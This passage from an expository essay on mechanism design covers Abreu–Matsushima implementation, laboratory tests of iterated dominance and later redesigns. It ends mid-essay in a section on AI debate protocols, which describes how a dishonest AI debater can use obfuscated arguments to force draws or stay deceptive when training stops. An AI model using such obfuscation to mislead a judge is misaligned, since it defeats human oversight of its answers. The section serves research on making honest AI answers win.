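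Glazer and Perry considered this easier to understand than a simultaneous mechanism. But the guide gives only the order of the steps, and Ann still has to think through nineteen later moves before she makes her first. Taking turns also brings back the puzzle of what Ben should expect from Ann if she opens with red, which Abreu and Matsushima had avoided.

### The first experiment

Sefton and Yavaş tested the simultaneous mechanism at Pennsylvania State University in 1993 and 1994, with 180 people recruited through campus fliers. Half of them played the red-blue game, in three sessions of 30 people. The number of pieces, T, was 4 in one session, 8 in another and 12 in the third. A hundred pieces, the number both sides had discussed in 1992, would have been too laborious to fill in and score by hand. Each person played one practice game and 14 games for money, always against a new opponent.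 The pairings also ensured that no one's earlier choices could influence a later opponent indirectly, through other players.

The fine was 90 points in every session. A match on red was worth 60 points with 8 pieces and 40 with 12, both less than the fine, so iterated elimination leaves only all-blue. With 4 pieces, a match on red was worth 120 points, more than the fine. A player's best reply is then to copy the opponent's sequence exactly, and there is no theoretical reason to expect blue over red. If the mechanism worked as designed, players would have chosen blue more often in the sessions with more pieces.

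The 8-piece and 12-piece sessions had less all-blue play than the 4-piece session. In the last seven games of the 8-piece and 12-piece sessions, only about one sequence in thirty was all blue. In the 4-piece session, all-blue play became steadily more common until 29 of the 30 players chose it in the final game.

Most people chose blue for a while, then switched to red and stayed there. By the second half of the sessions, fewer than 3 per cent of sequences followed any other pattern. The switch came after three or four blues on average, whether the sequence had 4, 8 or 12 pieces. The average was slightly higher in the longer games, but not significantly. The share of blue choices in a sequence fell significantly as the number of pieces rose.

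We would expect this pattern from people who carry the argument through a few rounds and then stop. Such limited reasoning also explains how the four-piece version could do so well, since three or four blues are all or nearly all of the sequence. The fine makes blue easier to choose on the last piece. After three matching blues, a fourth earns each player 60. If both chose red instead, each would earn 120 less the fine, or 30, and a player who chose red alone would lose 90. Blue is both the better outcome and the safer choice, so players don't need a chain of eliminations to reach it.

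The players who stopped early in the longer games did not necessarily make a mistake either. Suppose Ann has 12 pieces and expects Ben to switch to red after four blues. If she also switches after four, she earns 310 points. If she submits one more blue before switching, she avoids the fine and earns 360, the most she can get. If she submits 12 blues, she earns 80. So even a player who understands the whole proof should switch early if she expects the other player to.

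A fixed depth of reasoning hurts the designer most when the fine is small, and being able to use small fines is the theory's main attraction. If people stop after four blues however many pieces there are, a fine of 90 lets her use six pieces and get blue on two thirds of them. With a fine of 5, she needs at least 97 pieces and gets blue on about 4 per cent. In the general mechanism, the designer carries out one piece drawn at random, so with a small fine, a similar limit on the agents' reasoning would leave her with a very small chance of the outcome she wanted.

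### When the players want what the designer wants

In the red-blue game, players have to reason their way to a lower payoff. Sefton and Yavaş wondered whether the mechanism would work better if it were helping players reach a higher one, so their other 90 subjects played a game in which blue paid both players more than red but was riskier. Red was *risk-dominant*, which means roughly that it was the better bet for someone with no idea what the other player would do. In earlier experiments and a pilot of their own, people had settled for red in this game. Neither side in the 1992 dispute had questioned that the mechanism could help here.

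The fine was 160 points, again large enough to leave all-blue as the only surviving sequence with 8 or 12 pieces but not with 4. The table shows how often people submitted all-blue sequences in the two experiments.

| | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does theory require all-blue?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Blue pays less than red** | 29 of 30 in the last game | about 1 in 30 over the last seven games, both sessions together | (see 8 pieces) |
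| **Blue pays more than red** | 43% over 14 games | 11 of 30 in the first game, none in the last | 38% over 14 games |

The prediction failed again, though less badly. With 8 pieces, the people who began with all-blue gave it up as they gained experience. With 12 pieces, the share choosing all-blue stayed at about 38 per cent throughout. People in the 12-piece session also played more blues before switching than people in the 8-piece session, both in number and as a share of the sequence. Abreu and Matsushima's argument implies this effect, which counts against the idea that people bring a fixed limit of four steps to every game.

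The comparisons between sessions are weaker evidence than the individual figures. There was only one session for each number of pieces in each game, and people in a session learn from one another's choices. A few confident players early on might move one session towards blue and another towards red under the same rules. The 12-piece session's result may have been luck.

### Simultaneous and sequential versions compared

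Katok and colleagues ran the comparison again in 2000 with ten sessions, five for the simultaneous mechanism and five for Glazer and Perry's sequential one. They used ten pieces, a fine of 50, and the payoffs in the example above, so the designer again wanted the outcome that paid the players less. Business students, playing at computers, had to pass a quiz before they played three practice games and then 14 for money, almost always against new opponents.

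| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted outcome, first paid game** | 0 of 43 pairs | 3 of 44 pairs |
| **Predicted outcome, last game** | 30% | 18% |
| **Predicted outcome, all paid games** | 15% | 10% |
| **Range across sessions, last seven games** | 0% to 59% | 0% to 33% |
| **Undominated strategies, all paid games** | 95% | 98% (second movers) |

The sequential version did no better than the simultaneous one and was somewhat worse on most measures, but with five sessions of each, the differences were rarely significant. The clearest difference was in the share of individual choices that were blue in the last seven games, on which the simultaneous version did better, significant at the 10 per cent level. Taking turns should have helped if the main difficulty had been working out where to start. The result suggests that the length of the argument was the greater obstacle,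 or perhaps the need to trust the other player to complete it.

The figures for undominated strategies are more encouraging to a designer. In the simultaneous game, a sequence is dominated if it starts with red, and only 5 per cent of sequences did. People understood the fine and avoided the one choice that was bad against every opponent, but they stopped where the case for blue began to depend on what the other player would work out.

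They also learned as they played. In the first games people chose three or four blues before switching, much as in 1993. By the last game most choices were blue, and in 30 per cent of pairs both players chose only blue. Katok and colleagues suggest that people were adjusting towards better replies to the opponents they had recently met. If most opponents switch after four blues, a player does better by switching after five, and once enough people do that, switching after six is better still. Over repeated games, the elimination can then happen one step at a time without anyone having to think it through.

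Money may be one reason this happened in 2000 and not in 1993. When two players switch at the same piece, either could gain by adding one more blue. That gain was worth 30 cents at Katok and colleagues' exchange rate, but in the first experiment it was worth 7.5 cents with 8 pieces and 12.5 cents with 12. The quiz and the extra practice may have helped too. Neither paper varies these factors separately, so this is only a guess.

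Even with the larger gains, learning was unreliable. In two of the five simultaneous sessions, no pair reached the predicted outcome in the last seven games, while in another, 59 per cent did. Because results varied so much under identical rules, any single session from 1993 or 1994 is weak evidence.

### How many steps people take in other games

People show the same limit in other games. Katok and colleagues cite work by Miguel Costa-Gomes and others in which most people found the equilibrium in games that took one or two rounds of elimination to solve, but far fewer did in games that took three. Alon and colleagues found a similar pattern in data that Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang had collected online from people playing 200 games, with three choices per player and randomly drawn payoffs. Players' choices often matched the equilibrium when finding it took them one or two rounds, and did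 so significantly less often when it took three or more.

Economists often measure depth of reasoning with the *beauty contest*. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Since the average can't exceed 100, any number above 67 is a bad choice. If nobody goes above 67, any number above 45 is also a bad choice, and repeating the argument leads to zero. People typically stop after a few steps, though they go further with experience.

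But the number of steps a player reasons through doesn't show what kind of reasoning they used. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for classifying players' explanations. A player who argues that a number above 66 "makes no sense" is using dominance. A player who expects an average of 50, and therefore goes no higher than 34, is only responding to a guess about what the others will do, and has ruled nothing out.

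The same ambiguity affects the red-blue results. Four blues might mean that a player worked through four rounds of elimination, or that the player guessed most people would try three and added one, which takes a single step of reasoning. Sefton and Yavaş use the number of blues to indicate how many rounds people carry out, which may well be an overestimate. But a designer who only wants players to choose blue doesn't mind how they arrive at it, and guessing what others will do and responding to that guess can lead them to blue if the guesses rise with experience.

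Alon and colleagues find that games like these are unusual, which is a further reason to expect little from untrained intuition. People have few occasions to practise long eliminations before they meet one of these mechanisms. By their formula, elimination using unrandomised strategies solves three quarters of random games in which both players have two choices, but only about 35 per cent when one of them has ten. Most of the larger games it does solve take many rounds. Alon and colleagues find it remarkable that Abreu and Matsushima could approximate almost any goal using only games of such a rare kind.

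### Other mechanisms in the laboratory

Using a mechanism with a dominant strategy, which takes only one round of reasoning, doesn't always solve the problem of long chains of reasoning. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) review a long record of people missing dominant strategies. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is never worse than bidding anything else, yet subjects often bid something else. They do better in the English auction, where the price rises in public and a bidder only has to decide when to drop out.

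This seems at odds with Katok and colleagues' finding that 95 per cent of the sequences submitted in the simultaneous game were undominated. The kind of dominance may explain the difference. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is only weakly dominant, so bidding a little too high often costs bidders nothing, and they learn nothing from it. A sequence that starts with red always earns the player less than the same sequence starting with blue, and the instructions draw attention to the fine. If this explanation is right, Abreu and Matsushima's insistence on strict dominance has a practical benefit as well as a theoretical one, at least in the first round.

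Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a well-known sequential mechanism by John Moore and Rafael Repullo, which is designed to make a buyer and a seller reveal what a good is worth. In a substantial number of cases, participants lied even when both parties knew the value perfectly. Many of the lies came from people who were pessimistic about their partner's rationality. This direct evidence about beliefs, which the red-blue experiments had not collected, supports the same diagnosis, that someone can understand a mechanism and still depart from the predicted play because they doubt the other person.

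Large fines have problems of their own. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, studied mechanisms that let a party call for arbitration and impose heavy fines for lying or for calling it improperly. When one party used arbitration legitimately, the other often retaliated. After adding this desire to reciprocate to the theory, Fehr and colleagues designed a mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling. In Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, nobody decides to have anyone else fined, so there is less to retaliate against. Still, the finding gives designers reason to be wary of using a very large fine to avoid the long chain of reasoning.

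Some mechanisms designed for full implementation work well with real people. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) developed a two-stage mechanism in which the parties report simultaneously. In the laboratory, it induced truth-telling both with complete information and with some uncertainty about the facts. It produced more truthful reports and more efficient outcomes than several earlier mechanisms, and subjects were willing to use it when they had the choice.

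The case for having some mechanism is stronger than it might seem from the editor's first table of payoffs. People who all know a fact don't always report it honestly, even if the truth seems the natural thing to agree on. In *Truth by Consensus*, Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024) found that subjects routinely misreported an event they had all observed when they could make money by doing so, and that relying on the majority did not prevent this. They also show in theory that a consensus process can't guarantee the truth even if some participants have to be honest.

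### Larger fines, fixed partners and explanations

The experiments refute the prediction that ordinary people, meeting the mechanism for the first time, will complete every round of elimination. They come close to refuting the hope that a designer can always compensate for a smaller fine by adding pieces. They don't refute the theorem, because the players didn't satisfy its assumptions. They also tested only the chain of pieces, in a game where the designer knew what she wanted. The subjects had no state to report, so the experiments don't show whether people would be honest in a base report, which needs only one round of elimination.

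A designer could change several things before giving up on the chain. Sefton and Yavaş propose raising the fine until the mechanism works and treating the excess over the theoretical minimum as a measure of the players' psychological barriers. They suspect the excess might be large enough to outweigh the other incentives, and that a fine that works for one number of pieces might fail for more. Heavier penalties have some support from a different setting. Healy describes experiments on funding public goods in which play converged rapidly to equilibrium when the punishment built into the rules was large.

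Players could also keep the same partners. If each player responds to what the other did last time, a pair could move towards all-blue one piece at a time. Katok and colleagues report that Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton tried this in a game where the wanted outcome was also the best one for the players, and that the mechanism succeeded more often than with changing partners. But repetition changes the game, because a player who will meet the same opponent again may choose red now to encourage red later. Starting with red is then a dominated choice only in the last game.

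Abreu and Matsushima proposed explaining the mechanism to players, but these experiments did not test that. Sefton and Yavaş left out an explanation partly because they feared that subjects would take it as a hint about what the experimenter wanted, which would have made it impossible to tell whether they understood the mechanism or were just obeying. They also point out that an explanation is more persuasive in some games than in others. When blue pays more, the experimenter can honestly tell players that the fine will help them earn the maximum without anyone having to pay it. When blue pays less, an honest experimenter would have to explain why they will earn half as much as they could have.

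Ann also has to believe that the explanation has convinced Ben, though she doesn't need to be certain. Suppose that, in the game with 8 pieces and a fine of 90, people the explanation doesn't convince switch to red after four blues. All-blue is then Ann's best plan if she thinks more than half of her possible opponents will choose it. With 100 pieces and a fine of 5, the explanation would have to convince about two thirds of them, and the players would have to know that it had.

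## Redesigned mechanisms that need fewer rounds of reasoning

The editor needs 1,251 rounds of elimination because her fine is only 8 cents. If she could fine each reporter \$101, two rounds would be enough. Ann, Ben and Cara would each send a base report and a single verdict. As before, each reporter's base report would have a 1-in-300 chance of deciding the outcome alone. The editor would check Ann's verdict against Ben's base report, Ben's against Cara's and Cara's against Ann's, and anyone whose verdict failed would pay \$101.

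Under these rules, nobody's base report affects their own payments. An honest base report is worth 10 cents whatever the others do, so the first round deletes all the false ones. In the second round, each reporter knows that a false verdict will cost \$101. No change in what the editor prints is worth more than \$100 to any of them, so only honest verdicts remain. The editor can also reduce the probability of a wrong outcome without making anyone's message longer.

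People in the laboratory usually managed only one or two rounds of reasoning, which is a good reason to want an argument this short. But the reporters may not have \$101, and Abreu and Matsushima set out to avoid large fines. Later designs still aim for full implementation but look for other ways to achieve it.

### Removing the error

In the 1992 mechanism, the editor accepts a small probability of a wrong outcome because it keeps the base reports honest. Abreu and Matsushima removed this error two years later in *Exact Implementation*. Chen and colleagues reuse the technique in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, where the dictator lotteries run only when the agents' reports clash. If everyone tells the truth, the reports don't clash and the editor always gets the outcome she wants.

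The drawback is that honesty in the base report is now only weakly dominant. If Ann is sure that no reports will clash, her base report has no effect, and a lie does as well as the truth. The result depends on the assumption that she avoids the lie anyway. Abreu and Matsushima show that their mechanism is robust to the order in which strategies are deleted, a standard concern with weak dominance. The mechanism is also finite, works for any social choice function with three or more agents, and needs only arbitrarily small fines.

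A more serious weakness appears when the reporters are almost certain of the state but might have misread it. An argument that relies on breaking ties can then fail, because a slight doubt may break a tie the other way. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely that exact implementation can survive such doubts only if the goal satisfies Maskin's monotonicity condition. This holds even under the refined equilibrium notions that had seemed to make the condition unnecessary. The 1994 mechanism is therefore fragile for any goal that fails the condition, and much of its appeal was that it could reach such goals.

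The redesign doesn't shorten the chain of reasoning either, because small fines still require many pieces. *Exact Implementation* solves a different problem, so it doesn't answer the doubt that people reason through a hundred steps.

### Two rounds

*Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) goes back to accepting a small error and deleting only strictly dominated strategies, but its mechanisms finish in two rounds. It also allows agents to have private information.

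The messages in Arya and colleagues' mechanisms are short and stay the same length no matter how small the error must be, so greater accuracy no longer requires more pieces and more rounds. But their result requires conditions on the environment that they call separability, so it applies less widely than Abreu and Matsushima's, which is nearly universal.

Matsushima later found a design for markets with many traders that needs two rounds of reasoning. In *Large Auction Design in Dominance* (Matsushima 2004), the auctioneer divides the traders at random into two groups. Each group's bids determine market-clearing prices, and each group trades at the other group's prices.

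Suppose Ann wants to buy wheat in such a market. In an ordinary auction, she might understate her demand to keep the price down. Here her bid can only affect the price that the other group pays, so understating her demand would get her less wheat than she wants without lowering her own price. If Ann knows what the wheat is worth to her, honest bidding is a dominant strategy and one round of reasoning is enough. She needs a second round when its value to her depends on what other traders know, because she has to infer their information from prices, and she can do that only if she expects them to bid sensibly.

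The two groups' prices will differ a little, so purchases and sales within a group won't balance exactly. With many traders, a random split makes the groups nearly alike and the discrepancy small. Matsushima (2008), in *Detail-free mechanism design in twice iterative dominance*, proves that a mechanism for large economies comes arbitrarily close to the competitive allocation in two rounds of reasoning, under a minor restriction on the environment. The planner can write the rules without knowing the details of that environment.

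This design resembles the editor's \$101 scheme in that one person's report sets another person's terms. It doesn't need the heavy fine because each trader in a large market has little influence. A design with three reporters can't rely on this, since each may be able to change the verdict.

### A challenge in place of the chain

Chen and colleagues use a small number of agents and implement the outcome exactly. An agent can object to another agent's report, and the rules make objecting worthwhile only if the report is false.

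The reporters' problem has just two states, so we can use it to show how a challenge works. Only Ann and Ben take part here, with the same values as before. Each tells the editor "true" or "false". If they agree, the editor prints that verdict. If they disagree, she treats it as Ann challenging Ben and fines Ben. The table shows what the editor does in each case and its value to Ann in dollars.

| Ben's report | Ann's report | What the editor does | Worth to Ann if the claim is true | Worth to Ann if it is false |
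|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | "True" | Prints "true" | 30 | 0 |
| "True" | "False" | Prints nothing | 0 | 30 |
| "False" | "False" | Prints "false" | 100 | 100 |
| "False" | "True" | Prints "true" and pays Ann \$85 | 115 | 85 |

If the claim is true, Ann does better by saying so whatever Ben says, because she gets \$30 instead of \$0, or \$115 instead of \$100. If it is false, she also does better by saying so, with \$30 instead of \$0, or \$100 instead of \$85. Replacing "false" with "true" in print costs Ann \$70 if the claim is true and \$100 if it is false, so a payment between those amounts, such as the \$85 used here, tempts her to challenge only when Ben has lied.

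Every lie by Ann is therefore strictly dominated, and one round of reasoning removes them all. Ben then knows that Ann will be honest. If he lies, she will challenge him, he will pay the fine, and the editor will print something he likes no better than the honest verdict. Even a one-cent fine therefore makes lying worse for him than honesty. After two rounds both reporters are honest, the editor prints the right verdict with certainty, and no one pays anything.

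The large sum in this example is the \$85 that the editor must be ready to pay. She could reduce it by weakening the challenge. Suppose that when Ann challenges a report of "false", the editor pays her 85 cents and prints "true" only one time in a hundred, printing "false" otherwise. Ann still gains 15 cents by being honest, whether the claim is true or false. But Ben can now gain by lying. If the claim is true, his lie gets "false" printed 99 times in a hundred despite Ann's challenge, which is worth \$69.30 more to him than the truth, so the fine on him has to be larger than that. In a mechanism with only two rounds, the editor has to either threaten somebody with a large fine or promise somebody a large payment.

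### The general version

The example is short because the editor relies only on Ann's preferences. In general, which agent has a reason to object depends on the true state and on the false state the others have reported. Maskin's monotonicity condition guarantees that such an agent exists whenever the two states require different outcomes. Chen and colleagues call this agent a whistle-blower, and their mechanism has to work whichever agent it is.

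Each agent submits a base report of their own preferences and an account of everybody's preferences. The designer picks two agents at random and uses one to check the other. If their accounts agree and the checking agent's own preferences give no ground for a challenge, she carries out the outcome that the accounts call for. Otherwise, she usually carries out the challenger's alternative, but with a small probability runs a dictator lottery instead. She also compares the agents' accounts of each person's preferences. If Ann's and Ben's accounts differ about Ann's preferences, Ann pays a fine. Ben receives it if his account matches Ann's base report, and otherwise pays a fine himself.

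The fine is larger than anything an agent could gain by changing the outcome, so if Ann's base report is certain to be honest, everyone else will describe her preferences honestly too. Ann has a strict reason to make her base report honest whenever it might affect the outcome, as it can if accounts clash or somebody challenges.

Suppose that in some equilibrium all the agents describe the same false state and get the wrong outcome. Some agent can profit by challenging, so in equilibrium that agent does. But then the dictator lotteries have a chance of running, so everyone has a strict reason to give an honest base report, and the fines make everyone's account honest as well. This contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning covers random strategies. The agents can still agree on a false state if the designer wants the same outcome in that state as in the true one, but this does her no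 harm.

The mechanism is this complicated because agents may use random strategies. With at least three agents, the designer could ask each of them to name the state and fine those who disagree with the rest. Chen and colleagues show that a scheme of this kind implements any monotonic goal if agents never randomise. But when agents randomise, unwanted equilibria reappear, as they did in modulo games.

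The full mechanism works with as few as two agents and is robust to small doubts about the state. In a finite game, as these doubts shrink to zero, the equilibria can only approach equilibria of the game without doubts, all of which give the right outcome.

However, the mechanism's guarantee, as published in 2022, is for Nash equilibrium, and Ann's honesty no longer follows from deleting dominated strategies as it did in the two-state example. An agent whose base report will never matter has no strict reason to be honest in it. The agents avoid a long chain of reasoning because each is assumed from the start to predict correctly what the others will do. Since every equilibrium gives the right outcome, they don't have to find a particular one. But if Ann expects one equilibrium and Ben another, their accounts may clash, and the fines are heavy. Chen and colleagues extended their analysis to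 rationalizable strategies in a 2018 version of the paper, and Banerjee, Chen and Sun have since designed a mechanism for correlated equilibrium.

With real people, a challenge by Ann could also provoke the kind of retaliation that Fehr and colleagues observed, because it costs Ben money. Ben has already sent his report by the time he learns of the challenge, so he can't retaliate within the mechanism, but he might retaliate later if he expects to meet Ann again.

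All these challenges depend on preferences that change with the facts, so they don't help an editor whose reporters care only about money. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) instead uses what agents can prove. It requires a single finite mechanism to give the wanted outcome, with no payments, in every equilibrium and for all preferences within a known bound. That bound includes agents who don't care about the verdict at all, so the designer has to rely on their evidence to tell states apart.

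### Small fines bring the repeated reports back

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the large payments are a potential drawback, so they give a second version of their mechanism in which every payment can be as small as the designer likes. Each agent reports everyone's preferences many times, and the first to depart from their original report pays a fine, as in the 1994 mechanism.

The fine for the first departure has to meet nearly the same condition as in 1992. If the largest gain were \$100 and the fine 8 cents, each agent would have to repeat the account more than 1,250 times. The proof works through the repetitions one by one, but the agents don't have to reason that way because they are still in Nash equilibrium.

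The small-payment version usually needs three agents, for the same reason as the 1992 mechanism. Two are enough if one outcome is the worst for everybody in every state, because the designer can then threaten to impose it when they disagree. The goal must also satisfy monotonicity without payments, and the reporters' goal doesn't. If they all report "false" when the claim is true, the editor prints the outcome that each of them likes best, and nobody would challenge that without being paid. The theorem for small payments therefore doesn't cover the reporters, but the 1992 mechanism does, with an occasional wrong outcome.

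### When all agents want the same thing

Each of these mechanisms with fines must be able to hurt one agent more than the others, however small the fine. In 1992, Abreu and Matsushima assumed that each agent had a pair of lotteries suitable for this, much like Kunimoto's better and worse ones. Later authors made similar assumptions or simply assumed that money was available. In the proofs, the assumption seemed only to allow tiny punishments, so one might have hoped to do without it.

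Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), in *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, show that this can't be done in general. They consider agents who have identical preferences over everything a mechanism could bring about. Any mechanism then gives them a game of pure coordination, and if it is finite, some combination of strategies is best for all of them. Each agent's strategy in that combination is a best reply to the others' strategies, so it isn't strictly dominated and survives the first round. Because all of these strategies survive, each remains a best reply to the others in every later round, so none is ever removed.

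If the mechanism implements the designer's goal, the favourite must lead to the outcome she wants. That outcome must therefore be at least as good for the agents as what they could get by any joint lie about their information. Kunimoto and Serrano call this *restricted deception-proofness*. Ordinary incentive compatibility only requires that no agent can gain by lying alone.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara pool their earnings in a common purse and care only about the purse and the verdict. When the claim is false, the editor wants to print "false", so some set of messages must lead to that verdict. When the claim is true, they can send the same messages and again get "false", the sensational verdict, which they prefer by \$70. A small fine on Ann comes out of the common purse, so it can't turn her against the plan. The editor would have to pay more than \$70 into the purse whenever the claim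 was true, so honest verdicts would no longer be free.

Kunimoto and Serrano also give an example with private information, in which each agent is honest individually but the group is not. Three agents each have a private signal that points to option *a* or option *b*. Each signal independently points to *b* with probability 99 per cent. The option that most signals point to is worth 1 to each agent, and the other is worth 0. The designer, oddly, wants *b* if all three signals point to *a*. If exactly two do, she wants *a* with probability 90 per cent and *b* otherwise. If one or none does, she wants *b* with probability 90 per cent and *a* otherwise.

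| What the agents do | Expected value to an agent with signal *a* | Expected value to an agent with signal *b* |
|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 0.8999 | 0.9000 |
| This agent alone lies | 0.8842 | 0.8841 |
| All report *a* whatever their signal | 0.9801 | 0.9999 |

No agent gains by being the only one to lie. But if all of them always report *a*, the designer always chooses *b*, which is nearly always right, and everyone is better off. Once a third option is added so that the agents' preferences differ with their signals, the goal meets both conditions that Abreu and Matsushima had found necessary with private information. It still fails the new condition, so no finite mechanism can implement it in iteratively undominated strategies, even approximately.

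Ordinary money solves the problem by making preferences differ. Even if Ann and Ben agree about the verdict, Ann would rather get a dollar herself than have Ben get it, and a designer can use that difference to create a fine. The 1992 mechanism still applies to two agents who both prefer the same bad outcome, like the players in the red-blue game, as long as each cares about their own winnings.

### The designs compared

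| Design | Rounds or equilibrium notion | Size of fines | Agents | Wanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abreu and Matsushima, 1992 | Strict dominance; rounds increase as fines shrink | Arbitrarily small | Three or more | Approximate |
| Abreu and Matsushima, 1994 | Weak dominance; rounds increase as fines shrink | Arbitrarily small | Three or more | Exact |
| Arya and colleagues, 1995 | Strict dominance, two rounds | – | – | Approximate |
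| Matsushima, 2008 | Iterated dominance, two rounds | Prices in place of fines | Many | Approximate |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022, main version | Nash equilibrium, random strategies included | Larger than any possible gain | Two or more | Exact, for monotonic goals |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022, small payments | Nash equilibrium, random strategies included | Arbitrarily small | Three or more | Exact, for goals that are monotonic without money |

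## Debate protocols that seek honesty without extra fines

Ann, Ben and Cara all want to see "false" in print, and the editor needs fines because she can't change what they want. But people who design debates between AI systems choose the debaters' rewards. They usually make the game *zero-sum*, with one debater's gain equal to the other's loss, so the debaters can't both gain by agreeing on a lie. If the rules also let the honest side win, the designer seems to need no fines, base reports or chains of elimination.

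*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts a debate protocol as successful only if, in every equilibrium, the debater who answers the questions gets almost all of them right. This is full implementation, except that it allows a few wrong answers.

### What opposed interests settle

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, play a zero-sum game with two equilibria. In one, Alice plays A1 and Bob plays B1. In the other, they play A2 and B2. Alice can't gain by switching from A1 to A2 against B1, so A1 against B1 gives her at least as high a payoff as A2 against B1. Bob can't gain by switching from B2 to B1 against A2, and his gains are her losses, so A2 against B1 gives her at least as high a payoff as A2 against B2. The first equilibrium is therefore at least as good for Alice as the second. The same argument with the labels swapped shows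 that the second is at least as good for her as the first, so her payoff is the same in both.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game thus have the same payoff, which game theorists call the *value* of the game. The argument also shows that A2 against B1 has this payoff and is an equilibrium too, so equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. In the editor's first table, Ann could prepare for the truthful equilibrium and Ben for the lying one, and both would end up with nothing. This mismatch can't happen in a zero-sum debate, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees Alice at least the value whatever Bob does. She doesn't have to guess which equilibrium he expects.

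The value can also rule out dishonest equilibria. Suppose that honesty guarantees Alice 0.6, while any strategy that includes dishonest answers earns her at most 0.5 when Bob replies well. Then no equilibrium can contain a dishonest strategy, because Alice would gain by switching to honesty. The case for debate without fines depends on proving that such a gap exists.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) uses the value of a zero-sum game to design the judge's rule. The arguments each debater can make depend on facts the judge doesn't know. The judge announces in advance each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. If the debaters know each other's options, they play a zero-sum game under the rule in every possible state, and the judge can calculate from that game's value how often the wrong debater will win. She can then compare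 rules without predicting which equilibrium the debaters will play.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past rises, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but he doesn't know which side has the 32. He has time to check only four examples from each of two rival economists, and both can easily find four. However, the economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 different sets of four, while the one with 8 can choose from only 70.

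The politician can exploit this difference by marking about 0.45 per cent of all possible sets at random before he hears the economists. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and he draws the winner of each pair of marked sets at random. He announces all of this in advance. The economist with the stronger case will have about 160 marked sets, and the other will probably have none or one. The economist with the stronger case can therefore almost always find a winning set, and the politician favours the right side at least 99.99 per cent of the time. If the economists don't know each other's examples, he can instead rank all the sets at random and reward the higher-ranked submission. The wrong economist then wins about 0.2 per cent of the time.

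These rules use randomness but no fines. Heckett and Conitzer also give examples in which the best rule decides some verdicts at random. But good rules can be hard to find. Deciding whether a debate has a rule that never favours the wrong side is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The politician can check every example the economists give him, which judges of AI debates often cannot do.

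### Same value, different answers

When the judge can't check everything, a debater may be able to lie without losing. In the original form of recursive debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob picks one to dispute. They then split that subclaim, and so on, until the judge can check what is left.

Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice splits the integers from 2 to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but not which. Whichever range he picks, she can split it again. In an *obfuscated argument* like this one, both debaters know there is a flaw, but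 neither has the computing power to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw in older protocols. If a correct answer that Bob can't refute also ends in a draw, Alice is indifferent between truth and obfuscation. Both are equilibrium strategies with the same value, but they lead to opposite answers, so the theorem about equal values holds here but doesn't help the judge.

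Equilibria with the same value for the debaters can also differ in ways that matter to the judge, because debaters care about how often they win, while a judge may mind some errors more than others. Heckett and Conitzer note that when debaters have private information, two equilibria can lead to different losses for the judge.

The theorem also doesn't cover debaters who have not yet reached equilibrium. If lying lowers Alice's score by a thousandth of a point, she may still be lying when her training stops. The difference in score between honesty and lying has to be large enough for training to act on.

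### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with obfuscation by changing Bob's task. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks claims down, but instead of finding the flaw, Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
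2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then lists subclaims that together settle the question.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and an agreed rule (for example, "yes if most of them are true") turns it into an answer.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
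5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with a higher stake. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Bob first calls a claim 90 per cent likely, but his estimates for the subclaims imply only 60 per cent. Alice earns an average of 0.3 times the stake if she said "too high" and loses that much if she said "too low". When Bob's estimates are consistent, she can't gain on average either way.

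In the prime-number debate, Bob starts by saying that the number is certainly not prime. When Alice lists her ten ranges, he says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His probabilities are consistent, because the number isn't prime if any of the claims is false. Bob has therefore given each range a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so if she picks a range and says that his probability is "too low", she will gain 0.1 times the stake nine times in ten and lose 0.9 times the stake the tenth time. Her average gain is zero.

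If Alice did know, Bob could find out, because the proof lets him use her abilities as often as he needs. The proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and whose estimates she can't tell from the truth on average.

### Why an honest prover wins

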